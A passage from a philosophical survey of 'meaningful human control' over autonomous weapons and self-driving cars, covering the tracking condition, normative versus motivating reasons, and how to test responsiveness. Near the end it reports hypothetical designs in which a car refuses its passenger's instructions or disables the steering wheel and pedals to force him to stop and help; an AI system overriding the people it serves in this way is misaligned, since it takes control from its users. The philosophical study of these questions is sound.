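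Battaglia also argues that only persons can meet Fischer and Ravizza's two conditions for guidance control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can agree, because they apply the conditions to people who act through machines. Battaglia concludes that humans must keep ultimate authority over decisions about life and death. Battaglia thus defends meaningful human control and gives no reason to drop the tracking condition.

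### Responding without treating something as a reason

One reply to the objection is that its first premise is false, because a machine can respond to a reason without treating it as one. If a car brakes for children, cyclists and people in wheelchairs but drives on through a drifting plastic bag, and would do so in many different surroundings, then its behaviour depends on whether there is good reason to brake. This dependence is a literal fact about the car, and "responds" is a natural word for it.

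A critic can reserve the phrase "responding to reasons" for what the human driver does. This disagreement is more than verbal because the theory requires something that only the driver can provide. Guidance control includes recognising reasons, and a car that brakes for everything it should brake for has still not recognised that anything matters. The reply is therefore incomplete without an account of who recognises the reasons.

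Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the tracking relation in two ways. They introduce it as a relation between human moral capacities to respond to reasons and the actions of military systems. On this description, people respond to the reasons and the machine's behaviour follows them, so the objection's fifth premise, that the machine itself has to respond to reasons, is false. But their official condition requires the "decision-making system" to be responsive. If the system includes its operators, it contains people who treat facts as reasons. If the system is the machine alone, the objection applies in full, unless "responsive" means no more than it does for the car.

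Their slip in writing that a method M "would believe" that children are present is harmless as far as detection goes. But if M really had beliefs, it would be at least a simple kind of agent. A commander who relied on it would then be like someone relying on a subordinate, and M would be harder to describe as part of her own way of deciding.

### Acting as if

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, restate a position they first published in 2023. They accept that today's machines do not respond to moral reasons, and their position requires less than that. They distinguish minimal agents, which have beliefs, desires or intentions and can act on their own, from moral agents, which can also recognise moral considerations and act on them. Fischer and Ravizza call this further ability guidance control, but Veluwenkamp and Hindriks prefer the more neutral term "moral control".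 They usually treat autonomous machines as minimal agents, which have causal control over what they do but no moral control.

Such a machine should still act as if it responded to moral reasons, or in their words "emulate" moral control. They call it a "control gap" when an agent's causal control falls short of the moral control it should have or emulate.

Deciding how much a machine should emulate simply by comparing it with an adult human being is what they call the anthropomorphic mistake. They suggest that young children, who are not yet full moral agents either, may be a better model. They judge a machine by the risk it imposes on others. A drunk driver exposes others to a morally unacceptable risk, while a sober driver who has an accident because the sun is in her eyes, without being negligent, does not. An agent has a control gap exactly when it imposes unacceptable risks, and the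 limit may be stricter for machines than for people. Designers, manufacturers and regulators have a duty to close the gap, which they can do by improving the machine, enabling its operators to intervene, adding safety barriers, or restricting where it may go, for example by keeping drones away from built-up areas.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks thus accept that machines cannot respond to moral reasons, at least for now, and require suitable behaviour instead. This avoids the metaphor, but a machine can fail to track reasons without having a control gap, if the gap is defined by risk. A small, slow delivery robot that ignored every good reason to change its route might never endanger anyone. It would then have no control gap, even though it tracked nobody's reasons.

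This may not trouble them, because they think the worry about responsibility is confused. They take a responsibility gap to be a case in which blame is fitting but no human being can be blamed. They argue that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it, and that there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible. They conclude that fitting blame can always be attributed, so there are no responsibility gaps. Someone who believes in these gaps may reply that the family of a person killed by a machine can have good grounds for wanting somebody to answer for the death, even if nobody can. If the only aim is to keep risks acceptable, it is enough for the machine to act as if it responded to reasons, but if the aim is also to make it fair to hold a commander responsible, it matters whether the machine behaves well because of reasons that she or other people recognised.

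### Whether machines are agents after all

The remaining replies reject the objection's third premise, that autonomous systems are not agents. This premise is an old one. *Machine Intentions* summarises Lynne Rudder Baker's 1981 argument that machines cannot act because actions require intentions. More recently, Carissa Véliz has called algorithms "moral zombies" because they feel nothing.

Daniel Dennett's idea of the "intentional stance" suggests a way to credit machines with intentions. To take this stance towards something is to predict what it will do by assuming that it has beliefs and goals and will act rationally on them. People do this with a chess computer when they ask which move would be best, since nobody could predict its move by following the electronics. For Dennett, if the strategy works reliably and well, there is no further question about whether the computer really has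 beliefs. Saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is, by contrast, would not help anyone predict anything that was not already obvious.

On Dennett's view, a self-driving car may well believe that there is a cyclist ahead and want to avoid her. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser would be wrong to deny it beliefs and desires, and it would be correct to say that a method "would believe" something. Scanlon's requirement is harder to meet, because we can predict that a car will avoid cyclists without assuming that it takes their safety to count in favour of braking. A follower of Dennett could ascribe this attitude too if doing so improved the predictions, for instance if the car weighed new considerations as a conscientious driver would.

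Functional accounts define agency by how a system is organised and what it does. In 2009, Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues proposed that an agent is something that distinguishes itself from its surroundings and actively regulates its interactions with them according to its own norms. A single living cell qualifies. A robotic vacuum cleaner also regulates its interactions with its surroundings, but the norms it follows are probably not its own, because the manufacturer chose them.

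The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that a military robot, to be useful, has to tell friend from foe and combatants from noncombatants, as a soldier does. Since the robot will sometimes get this wrong, it should also be able to interpret human expressions of blame and respond to them appropriately. Such a robot would do something Battaglia says machines cannot do, though Battaglia would presumably call it simulated morality.

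Critics who hold this view risk arguing in a circle. *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots* notes that some conceptions of moral agency require an agent to be responsive to moral reasons and able to justify its moral judgments. If moral agency is defined by these two abilities, it is trivially true that only moral agents have both. Critics then cannot argue that a machine is unresponsive because it is not a moral agent, so they have to show that it is unresponsive by other means.

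Defenders of the tracking condition should be careful about arguing that machines are agents. If a weapon has goals and acts for reasons of its own, its commander is giving orders to another agent rather than using a tool. The decision to obey would then belong to the weapon, just as it belongs to a soldier who is ordered to fire. It would be harder to show that she controlled such a weapon, because its reasons might come to differ from hers. The condition requires the system to follow human reasons, and a machine with no reasons of its own at least cannot act on those instead.

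### Reasons that nobody foresaw

If machines are not agents, people have to recognise all the relevant reasons, and they may miss some. Suppose a commander sends out a weapon to destroy a certain type of military truck and cannot contact it afterwards. A river then floods, and the enemy uses the trucks to evacuate a school. Nobody who designed or deployed the weapon thought of this. A soldier who saw the children climbing into the trucks would realise at once that he had a reason not to fire, even if his orders did not cover floods.

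The weapon may still do the right thing. Its designers may, for whatever reason, have made it hold fire whenever it detects children. Or they may have made it hold fire whenever a scene differs too much from those in its tests, because they recognised a general reason for caution, that they cannot foresee everything. But the weapon then has to detect that the scene is unusual, and it may rely on a proxy that fails as easily as snow did for wolves. Without either provision, the weapon will treat the trucks like any other legitimate target and attack them.

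## Which reasons a system is supposed to track

Nobody who sent the weapon knew that the flooded trucks were carrying schoolchildren. Whether the weapon failed to track human reasons depends on what a reason is. If reasons are facts that count for or against an action, it failed, because the children's presence counted decisively against an attack. If reasons are instead what the commander has in mind, the weapon may have tracked them exactly, since she wanted to destroy trucks of that type and believed the enemy was using them to fight.

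Veluwenkamp argues that the tracking condition is ambiguous between normative and motivating reasons and that it should be about normative ones. He argues that this creates a problem for anyone who also uses the condition to find out who is responsible for harm.

### Facts, intentions and plans

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that a system must adapt to the morally relevant features of its circumstances, which include people's mental states and features of the external world. They also write that its behaviour should covary with a human agent's moral reasons, but they do not say whether these reasons are mental states or facts about the world.

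Their example of children at the target suggests both that reasons are facts about the world and that they are in the soldiers' minds. They ask what would happen if the soldiers' moral reasons were different, and add in brackets that there might be young men with explosives instead of children, which is a change in the world. But they then contrast this with a case in which the *world* is different, as if the first change had been in the soldiers' minds.

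Later writers mostly take the reasons to be in people's minds. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (2019) applies the tracking condition to cars that can switch between human and automatic driving. On their account, a system should covary with "human patterns of (moral) reasoning". A car may steer right because the driver intends to leave the motorway, to get home, or to go to bed early so that she can do her job well the next day. They count all of these as reasons, along with social norms and values, and order them by how closely each influences the system's behaviour. Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues' *Full platoon control in Truck Platooning* (2018) uses "reasons" for any factor that can motivate and explain human behaviour, such as intentions and plans. Veluwenkamp finds much the same usage in Steven Umbrello's 2020 work on smart homes, which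 refers to intentions, objectives and strategies.

Veluwenkamp objects that none of these things is strictly a reason. The driver's intention to steer right does not itself count in favour of steering right. Her reason may be that the exit leads to her house, and a designer has to know whether the car should track that reason or her intention. The two can differ, because people can have intentions that conflict with their own goals and make plans that they have good reason to abandon.

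The difference probably comes from the philosophers the later writers relied on. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio took their concepts from the philosophy of action, especially from Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that intentions matter because they make sense of what people do. A bad reason serves that purpose as well as a good one, but a theory of responsibility is meant to establish whether someone was able to act well.

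Calvert and colleagues invented a story to compare meaningful human control with direct control of a vehicle, and it also illustrates this difference. John drives the first truck in a platoon, a convoy in which automated trucks closely follow a leader, and must deliver cargo from Eindhoven to the Europort in Rotterdam. He has had bad experiences with the signposted exit, so he decides to take the next one, but tells nobody for fear of losing face. Some of the drivers behind him notice, grab the steering wheel and leave at the signposted exit. The others follow John and end up stranded in a provincial town. If a reason is anything that motivates someone, the trucks that stayed with John tracked his reasons well. But there was good reason to take the signposted exit, and only the drivers who grabbed the wheel responded to that reason.

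### What Alida's robot should pack

Alida had a motivating reason to take her umbrella but no normative one, because she was wrong about the weather. Veluwenkamp says that she could also make a normative mistake, a mistake about what counts in favour of what. In his example, she fails to realise that rain is a reason to take an umbrella. This reverses the original case, since she would then have a normative reason and no motivating one. A better example would be Alida taking her umbrella because it was Tuesday. She would be right about the day but wrong to think it was a reason to take an umbrella.

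Suppose a household robot packs a bag for Alida, who intends to take an umbrella because she wrongly believes it will rain. A robot that tracks her intention packs the umbrella, while one that tracks normative reasons checks the forecast and leaves it at home. But Alida's motivating reason includes a desire to stay dry, and a robot that combined this desire with accurate information about the weather would also leave the umbrella at home. Since the tracking condition covers facts as well as people's reasons, even a robot that served only what Alida wants could correct her mistake.

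Correct information doesn't help if someone wants the wrong thing. A commander who wants to kill prisoners may know who and where they are. A weapon that served her desires would kill them no matter how good its sensors were, while a weapon that tracked normative reasons would not. Veluwenkamp admits that the umbrella example is rather insignificant, but the choice between the two kinds of reason matters in cases like the commander's.

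### What the addict fails to respond to

Veluwenkamp bases his case for normative reasons on Fischer and Ravizza's theory, which is meant to distinguish people who are responsible for their actions from people who are not, such as a drug addict with irresistible desires. He argues:

1. A drug addict with irresistible desires is not responsible for taking the drug, because she does not respond to reasons in the right way.
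2. She does act on motivating reasons, since she wants the high and believes that the drug will cause it.
3. So the reasons to which she fails to respond must be normative ones, such as the fact that she would have a better life if she stopped.
4. If the tracking condition gets its plausibility from theories of this kind, it must be about normative reasons too.

If responding to motivating reasons were enough, the addict would easily pass the test. She would leave the drug alone if she stopped wanting it, or if she came to believe that the syringe contained only water. Someone under hypnosis also acts on beliefs and desires, so he would pass too. The test would fail to distinguish either of them from a responsible person.

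However, this argument is about the whole mechanism behind an action, and it doesn't show that every part has to respond to normative reasons. The addict's arm does what she intends. The fault is in how she forms that intention, so an arm that responded to normative reasons would not give her more control. Likewise, a machine might only need to follow people's intentions, provided that those people can recognise good reasons and act on them. The whole mechanism would then respond to normative reasons even though the machine tracked motivating ones.

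Umbrello proposed that a smart heating system should covary with its user's moral reasoning. Veluwenkamp replies that designers should make it covary with the reasons she has, because people do not always reason well. His demand is most convincing for a machine that acts when nobody can correct it, like the weapon that attacked the flooded trucks.

It also matters which part of the mechanism one has in mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a commander who knowingly uses an unsuitable weapon for an unlawful attack. They count the weapon as tracking her reasons, by which they seem to mean her motivating reasons, and sensibly conclude that she is to blame. If the weapon itself had to act on normative reasons, the attack would fail the tracking condition, and the commander could plead that her weapon had been out of control.

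Fischer and Ravizza avoid a similar absurdity about people by asking whether a mechanism is able to respond to good reasons. An ordinary thief's mechanism usually is, even while he is stealing. Someone who takes the tracking condition to be about normative reasons can say the same of the commander and her weapon taken together, because she could have recognised that the attack was unlawful and left the weapon at the base.

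### Reasons that depend on desires

Some philosophers, known as reason internalists, hold that a person's normative reasons always depend on her motivations. If they are right, a system can hardly track someone's normative reasons without taking into account what she wants.

In a footnote, Veluwenkamp objects that on the internalist view, a thoroughly bad man has no reason to improve his life unless he already has some motivation to do good, which many people find hard to accept. Veluwenkamp compares the case to scientific belief, which should respond to the evidence and not to what the scientist wants to be true.

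Some internalists, such as Christine Korsgaard and Michael Smith, reply that everyone would have the same motivations in some idealised condition, and that people's reasons depend on those motivations. Veluwenkamp points out that a system would then have to track these ideal motivations, so tracking what people actually want would still be a mistake. Other internalists may accept that the bad man has no reason to be good. In that case, Veluwenkamp says, his paper at least makes explicit what the theory of meaningful human control assumes about reasons.

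Even an internalist who relies on people's actual desires does not have to say that machines should track intentions. Alida wants to stay dry, and on a sunny day this desire gives her no reason to carry an umbrella. The internalist disagrees with Veluwenkamp about the commander who wants to kill her prisoners. If sparing them would serve nothing she cares about, the internalist has to say she has no reason to spare them. A weapon could then spare them only by tracking somebody else's reasons, such as those of the legislators who made killing prisoners a crime.

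### Whose reasons they are

The view that tracking is about normative reasons has an awkward consequence for responsibility. Veluwenkamp argues as follows:

1. Meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible if a system causes harm.
2. The tracking condition plays an important role in assigning this responsibility.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, the tracking condition cannot play an important role in assigning responsibility.
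4. Therefore, meaningful human control is incompatible with the view that all reasons are agent-neutral.

To defend the first premise, Veluwenkamp points out that "meaningful human control" is a technical term, so a good definition should solve the problem people wanted the term for. That problem was mainly the responsibility gap, which raises the questions of whether the right person is responsible when a system causes harm and whether anybody can tell who that person is. If many people worked on a system, or if nobody can see how its software reaches its results, the right people may be responsible without anyone being able to identify them. Suppose a drone counted as under meaningful human control whenever it chose the option with the fewest casualties. This might be an admirable aim, but if the drone killed somebody unjustly, the definition would not help anyone find out who was responsible.

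Veluwenkamp supports the second premise by citing the theory's defenders. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that identifying the people who have the relevant reasons helps determine who controls a system, and to what extent. He also quotes Calvert and colleagues, who hold drivers fully responsible for a vehicle's behaviour to the extent that it fully responds to their intentions. Veluwenkamp finds the idea attractive because it can connect a person to an action without a direct causal link between them.

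However, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven gave tracking a more modest role in 2018. They wrote that a system without tracking lacks the rational control that grounds responsibility, but they used the tracing condition to identify who is responsible. Tracking could therefore be necessary for responsibility without identifying the responsible person.

The third premise uses a distinction that Thomas Nagel introduced in 1970. One can state a reason as a general rule about any person p and any action A:

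- **Agent-relative:** if A is a visit to p's mother, then p has a reason to do A.
- **Agent-neutral:** if A increases happiness, then p has a reason to do A.

A reason is agent-relative if the condition for having it must refer to the person whose reason it is. For example, under an agent-relative rule, everyone might have a reason to visit their own mother. Under an agent-neutral rule that promotes happiness, a man has a reason to visit his mother only because it would increase happiness, and he has an equally strong reason to visit a stranger who would enjoy it as much.

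According to classical utilitarianism, everyone should do whatever maximises happiness, so all moral reasons are agent-neutral. Deontologists, who think some actions are wrong even if they have the best results, typically accept some agent-relative reasons. For instance, I may have a reason not to steal even if my theft would prevent several thefts by others.

Suppose that utilitarianism is true and that an automated car is approaching a child. The fact that braking would save the child is a reason for the passenger to make the car brake. It is also a reason for the engineer, the manufacturer and the legislator to ensure that cars brake for children. If the car brakes, it has tracked a reason that all of them share, so we cannot use tracking to tell which of them was in control. Motivating reasons would avoid this problem, because a belief or a desire always belongs to somebody.

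A utilitarian might reply that these people can act on the same reason in different ways. The passenger could have pressed the emergency stop, and the engineer could have tested the brakes. This difference matters for who is to blame, but identifying it requires asking what each of them knew and could do, which is much closer to tracing than to tracking.

The problem doesn't depend on utilitarianism being true. Veluwenkamp notes that most other consequentialists, and even some deontologists, accept many agent-neutral reasons, and the reason to save a child on the road is likely to be one of them. So even someone who rejects utilitarianism cannot count on tracking to identify a responsible person after a serious accident.

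### Three ways out

Defenders of the theory could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral. Veluwenkamp thinks this has a drawback, because many moral theories hold that all reasons are agent-neutral, and many non-philosophers accept some version of consequentialism. It would be odd if engineers had to reject these theories before they could use the tracking condition. But he adds that many participants in the debate write as if reasons were agent-relative, so they may not mind rejecting such theories.

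Another option is to say that tracking is about motivating reasons after all. This is compatible with every moral theory, but it gives up the support that the tracking condition gets from theories of individual responsibility. Its defenders would need other support, which they might look for in engineering. In 1985 John Michon divided a driver's task into planning the trip, manoeuvring in traffic and operating the controls. As Mecacci and Santoni de Sio paraphrase him, a vehicle is under someone's control to the extent that it responds to that person's plans, manoeuvres or operations. They consider this notion too weak because it could count people as being in control when they have only very loose control over what a car does, and because it would allow software to be in control although only humans can be responsible.

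Veluwenkamp prefers to give up the claim that tracking helps to assign responsibility. The tracking condition would then require only that a system respond to the relevant normative reasons and facts, and the tracing condition alone would determine who is responsible. He offers little argument for this beyond the costs of the alternatives, but it is appealing because it preserves the link with theories of responsibility, is compatible with utilitarianism, and relies on the tracing condition's existing description of the person to look for.

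This relies heavily on the tracing condition, which requires at least one such person but doesn't show how to divide the blame if ten people fit the description. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio at least hoped to determine how far each person was in control.

The purpose of tracking also becomes less clear. If only tracing mattered for responsibility, tracking would just require machines to behave well, and its place in a theory of control would be hard to explain. Defenders can avoid this problem by returning to the modest role tracking had in 2018, in which nobody has the right kind of control without tracking, and tracing then identifies the person who has it.

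### Good reasons that nobody holds

If reasons are facts, requiring a system to track *human* reasons rules out much less than it seems to, because a fact can be a reason for humans to do something even if no human has noticed it or would care about it.

Responding to a fact that no person has in mind is often harmless. For example, if a car slows down for a patch of ice that nobody knows about, it is applying a general reason that its makers and passengers already accept, since they want it to avoid slippery roads.

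Cases where nobody accepts the reason even in general are harder. Suppose that the suffering of small animals matters much more than people think, and that a fleet of cars has learned to brake for every hedgehog. The manufacturer never intended this, the law does not require it, and everyone involved wants the cars to drive on. The cars are still tracking a normative reason, since the suffering of hedgehogs is, by assumption, a good reason for people to brake. They may behave better than any human driver, but it would be strange to say that they are under *human* control.

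Veluwenkamp could answer that tracking is only one of the two conditions and that the other, tracing, involves a human being. But the manufacturer's engineers may have all the understanding that tracing requires and still dislike what the cars do. If they could reprogram the cars and chose not to, one might say they had accepted the reason after all. If they could not reprogram them, the cars would seem to meet both conditions even though nobody was in control.

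One could instead require that a system track only good reasons that some relevant person accepts. This would exclude the hedgehog cars, but also the weapon that carries out an unlawful attack exactly as its commander wants, unless one again counts the commander's ability to refrain as part of the mechanism.

### The gambler and the flower bed

A car can also make better decisions than its passenger. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, imagines a gambling addict who tells his automated car to drive him to a casino to gamble away his child's college fund. The decision is terrible, but Kozlovski doubts that the car should refuse. He does think a car would be sensible to refuse to run over a neighbour's flower bed for revenge. Someone who wants cars to track only normative reasons therefore has to explain why a car should obey one bad instruction and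 not the other.

They could answer that people have a normative reason to respect each other's choices, even bad ones. A taxi driver who took the gambler to the casino would usually be doing nothing wrong, while one who drove over the flower bed would. A car that tracked all the normative reasons would track this one too. But the gambler's child stands to lose far more than the neighbour, so it isn't enough to say that people may make their own mistakes as long as they don't harm others. Designers would also have to decide how far a car should take into account what its passengers do after they get out. Kozlovski discusses a proposal by Siebert and colleagues to set moral limits in advance on what a car considers. For example, a car might stay off lawns except in emergencies but never evaluate a passenger's choice of destination.

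The gambler also resembles Veluwenkamp's drug addict. If his desire to gamble is irresistible, he is not responding to his good reasons, whether he drives to the casino or walks. A car that would not take him there might protect his child's money, but it would not give him more control over his actions.

Kozlovski also objects that good reasons often fail to settle what to do, but he is less strict than Veluwenkamp about the word "reasons". Writers on meaningful human control use it for goals, plans, norms, intentions and values, and he defends this because it keeps the theory flexible. Norms and values may matter most in one design, and preferences and goals in another. Using one word for all of them ensures that nobody excludes a factor that turns out to be important. In his example, a car follows its passenger's instructions about where to go but ignores the passenger's goal of causing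 a traffic jam by driving slowly in the left lane.

However, getting to the destination and causing the traffic jam are both goals of the passenger, so in the broad sense both are reasons. The car should serve only the first, presumably because there is good reason to take people where they want to go and none to block the road. Kozlovski says that the system has to assess how relevant and important each factor is. But he also says that people weigh normative reasons against each other, whereas someone either acted for a motivating reason or did not. If a car has to weigh its passenger's goals, it has to assess how strongly each one favours an action, which is a question about normative reasons.

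The broad usage is still convenient for engineers. No sensor can detect normative reasons as such, so a car must rely on inputs such as instructions, traffic signs and the positions of other road users. Veluwenkamp can accept all of these, since he allows that goals, norms and values may matter through their relation to reasons. A passenger's instruction is usually good evidence of what there is reason to do, just as snow was good evidence of a wolf in the hand-picked photographs. A car that tracked only instructions would go wrong whenever that evidence was misleading.

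## Whether the condition is too vague to apply

Even if everyone agreed that machines should track normative reasons, critics could object that the tracking condition is too vague for an engineer to test whether a car meets it. She would need to know which of these reasons the car must respond to, how reliably it must do so, whose reasons they are, and whether the driver and the road are part of what she is testing.

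The objection is awkward for Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven because vagueness was one of the problems they set out to solve. They complained that policymakers and designers had no detailed theory of what "meaningful human control" means, and so could not derive regulations and design guidelines from it. If their own definition contains several undefined terms, it may leave policymakers and designers with the same problem.

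### Four open terms

The condition requires the reasons to be *relevant* but includes no test for deciding which to leave out. Almost anything can be relevant to driving, from a child in the road to the noise a car makes outside a hospital at night.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's design guideline requires a system to track the relevant reasons "in a sufficient number of occasions", though the word "sufficient" is not in their official condition. They need some such qualification because no machine gets everything right. But they do not say whether a car that brakes for 99 children out of 100 is sufficiently responsive.

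The condition also leaves open *which humans* count. The people Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention, from operators to legislators, all help to shape the system. A cyclist whom the car is about to overtake has no such role, although she has more at stake than most of them.

The fourth open term is *system*. Suppose a town sets the speed limit outside a school too high, and a car drives at exactly that limit. If the system is only the car and its driver, it is following the town's rule as it should, but if it also includes the town's traffic rules, it is failing to respond to the children's safety. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio prefer the wider reading, on which a driving system includes the whole traffic environment and its legal and political infrastructure. They also want cars to respond to traffic rules, so the same rule can be both part of the system and something the system tracks.

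### What counts as the same method

Nozick's theory of knowledge has a similar problem. In one of his examples, a grandmother sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he were ill, her family would tell her he was fine, to spare her the worry, and she would still believe he was well. This violates Nozick's third condition, although she plainly knows he is well because she is looking at him. Nozick solved this by holding her method fixed. If her grandson were ill and she still formed her belief by looking at him, she would notice.

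Whether the condition is met then depends on what counts as the same method. Suppose the grandmother sees well by day but poorly at dusk, and her grandson visits at noon. Her method could easily have misled her if it is looking, but not if it is looking in daylight. Someone who describes a method narrowly enough can make any correct answer seem reliable, because the method then applies to no other situation.

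Nozick suggested that two methods are the same if they seem the same "from the inside" to the person using them. This cannot help with a car, which presumably has no inside in that sense. Fischer and Ravizza had the same difficulty with mechanisms and assumed that every action has an intuitively natural one. That may be reasonable for a person deliberating, but a car's braking can depend on a camera, a particular version of the software, another company's map and a driver who is supposed to watch the road. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven used M for a "mechanism, system, or method" but did not explain how to choose between a broad and a narrow description of it.

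One solution is to allow a restriction in the description of a machine's method only if something enforces it. If a car cannot detect pedestrians at dusk, its makers may describe its method as "driving by day" only if the car will not drive at dusk. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) uses a related idea, the "moral operational design domain". The car should track human reasons within this domain and properly hand over control and responsibility to people if it leaves. This solution is only partial, because somebody still has to decide where the domain ends.

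### One car in 1,000 situations

In an invented example, engineers test an automated car in 1,000 simulated situations, each of which gives it a good reason to change what it is doing. In 600 of them, somebody's safety is at stake, and the car responds correctly in 594. In 250, the law requires the change, and the car gets 245 right. In 100, an unwritten convention calls for courtesy, such as letting a bus pull out, and it gets 60 right. In the remaining 50, the passenger has a reasonable wish, such as for a gentler ride because she feels sick, and it gets 20 right.

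| Reasons that count as relevant | Correct responses | Pass mark 90% | Pass mark 95% | Pass mark 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 594 of 600 (99.0%) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Safety and law | 839 of 850 (98.7%) | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Safety, law and courtesy | 899 of 950 (94.6%) | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| All four | 919 of 1,000 (91.9%) | Pass | Fail | Fail |

The car behaves the same way in every row. A manufacturer who saw the results first could choose the list and the pass mark to fit those results.

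The result also depends on what counts as part of the system. Suppose a driver sat in the simulator and would have braked in time in four of the six situations where the car failed to protect someone. The car alone still scores 99.0% on safety, but the car and driver together score 99.7%. If the pass mark is 99.5%, only the car and driver together pass.

The engineers could also add 1,000 easy motorway situations. If the car got them all right, its score on the full list would rise from 91.9% to just under 96%, and the car would pass a 95% threshold without having improved. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to respond correctly in a great variety of surroundings, which discourages this kind of padding, but they do not say how many situations of each kind to include.

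One might object that no sensible engineer would count a missed child and a missed bus equally. But then she has to choose weights, and these can also change the result. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, found this when they scored four possible manoeuvres for a simulated car behind a cyclist riding at 5 km/h, on a road where overtaking is illegal. They considered a policymaker who wants the car to keep to its lane, a driver who wants to save time, and a cyclist who wants enough space and does not want a car behind her for long. The score of a manoeuvre is

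$$S = B\,(w_1S_1 + w_2S_2 + w_3S_3)$$

where $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$ measure from 0 to 1 how well the manoeuvre suits each person. The weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ add up to 1 and determine how much each person counts. $B$ is a balance factor, which is 1 if everyone counts equally and 0 if anyone counts for nothing.

With equal weights, overtaking through a small gap scored highest and staying behind the cyclist, the only lawful manoeuvre, scored lowest. This ranking conflicts with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's earlier claim that an automated car should always obey all the traffic rules. With other weights, other manoeuvres came first.

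The balance factor does not help choose a manoeuvre, because for any given weights it multiplies all four scores by the same number. It gives equal weights a higher score, but these are not obviously fair when one person wants to save time and another wants to avoid injury. Each person's score is also an average over the whole manoeuvre, so a moment of dangerous closeness can have little effect on it, which may help to explain why the small gap did so well. The simulation looks for better manoeuvres once the score drops below 0.7. If the driver's weight were 0.6 and the others' 0.2 each, $B$ would be less than one half, and even a manoeuvre that suited everyone perfectly would score below that threshold.

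### The defence from context

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that their condition leaves questions open. They call meaningful human control "context- and norm-dependent", and say that designers must first identify the relevant people and reasons and decide how much responsiveness to require. For example, a car need not be able to comply with the laws of armed conflict, and a robot that looks after patients should respond more readily to signs of distress than one that serves customers in a shop.

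This is a good answer to anyone who demands a single list of relevant reasons and a single threshold for all machines. The word "safe" is useful even though it also means different things for a ladder and a nuclear reactor. Borderline cases don't make the condition empty either, because some cases are clear. The program that recognised wolves by the snow behind them fails at any reasonable threshold, and any reasonable list for a car includes pedestrians' safety.

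But a word can depend on context and still be vague within each context. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that cars should sometimes follow *some* unwritten conventions as well as the traffic rules. An engineer can look up the rules, but she can't learn from them how to handle the 100 situations that call for courtesy. She also can't show that a car is "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive until someone decides what would count as passing.

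Explicit rules for each context could make the condition less vague. Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini propose such rules for weapons, as Calvert (2025) describes in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*. The "if" part of each rule describes the mission, the place and how the weapon will carry out its task, and the "then" part states what human control the weapon needs. Similar rules could state which reasons a car must track and how reliably, though somebody would need the authority to write them.

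Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also admit that leaving everything to context is risky, because designers who have to pick reasons from "a vaguely specified space of 'relevance'" may choose arbitrarily, which would be morally problematic. They think a theory should at least provide an objective framework for identifying and prioritizing reasons, though they do not expect it to remove all disagreement about values.

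### From conditions to criteria of degree

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio first propose treating tracking and tracing as criteria instead of conditions. A system either meets a condition or does not, but it can satisfy a criterion to a greater or lesser extent. They think the 2018 paper described the ideal, whereas designers need to know how close a system comes to it and how to bring it closer.

On this view, the car that scores 91.9% tracks human reasons to a fairly high degree rather than simply failing. Its designers can conclude that they should work on courtesy and passengers' wishes next, and they can compare it with another car without agreeing on a pass mark.

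The degree still depends on the list, since the same car scores 99.0% if only safety counts. And people need a threshold again whenever they have to make a yes-or-no decision, as when a regulator decides whether to approve the car or a court decides whether its driver had enough control to deserve blame.

### The proximity scale

They also propose ordering reasons on a proximity scale. Values and norms are at the distal end, furthest from what the system does, followed by people's plans. Intentions to do something immediately, such as braking, are at the proximal end.

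In the example of the driver leaving the motorway, her intention to steer right is the most proximal reason, while her plan to go home and her aim of doing well at work are more distal. A car can respond to some of these reasons but not others. If an accident has blocked the exit, a car that steers right follows her intention to steer right but spoils her plan to go home.

A reason's place on the scale depends on time and complexity. Distal reasons are usually further from the action in time, and they can be broken down into simpler ones. Going home, for example, involves taking certain roads, which involves making particular turns and changes of speed. Only the order of reasons in time matters, so a long delay need not make a reason distal. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio imagine a vehicle on Mars that steers away from a crater about 14 minutes after somebody on Earth intends it to, and they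 still count this intention as proximal. They do not say how to classify a reason when time and complexity conflict, as when a passenger decides a week in advance to turn left at a church.

The proximity scale extends Michon's three levels of driving control: strategic, tactical and operational. Each level constrains the ones below it. In the motorway example, they are roughly going home, taking the exit and turning the wheel. Michon's model has only these levels because it describes a driver's tasks. The proximity scale also includes the driver's reasons for going home and the norms of her society. It links kinds of reason to the people who typically have them, such as immediate intentions to drivers and regulations to governments, so people who never touch the car can have some control over it.

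Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the scale to a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry. The car was responsive to the driver's proximal intentions, since it would have slowed down if he had pressed the brake. But he also had the more distal aim of arriving safely, which the car did not serve. Its sensors failed to recognise the lorry, and it did not detect that the driver was not going to intervene. If it had detected this, it could have slowed down gradually and stopped in the emergency lane. They conclude that more automation can mean more human control.

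They also describe a simple algorithm that a car with suitable technology could follow:

1. Ignore any reason that conflicts with a more distal one.
2. Respond to the most proximal reason that rule 1 allows.

In Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's first story, Lucy distrusts her car's autopilot and drives herself home through thick fog. The car lets her drive until she is about to hit a wreck she cannot see. Her intention to drive straight on now conflicts with her plan to get home safely, so the car steers around the wreck. In the second story, John comes to the same place, knows he ought to help and tries to drive past. His car disables the steering wheel and pedals, pulls over and tells him to get out and help, because the legal duty to rescue people is more distal than his plan to go home. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not insist that cars should behave like John's, and note that other algorithms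 could give the driver more control.

### What the scale settles

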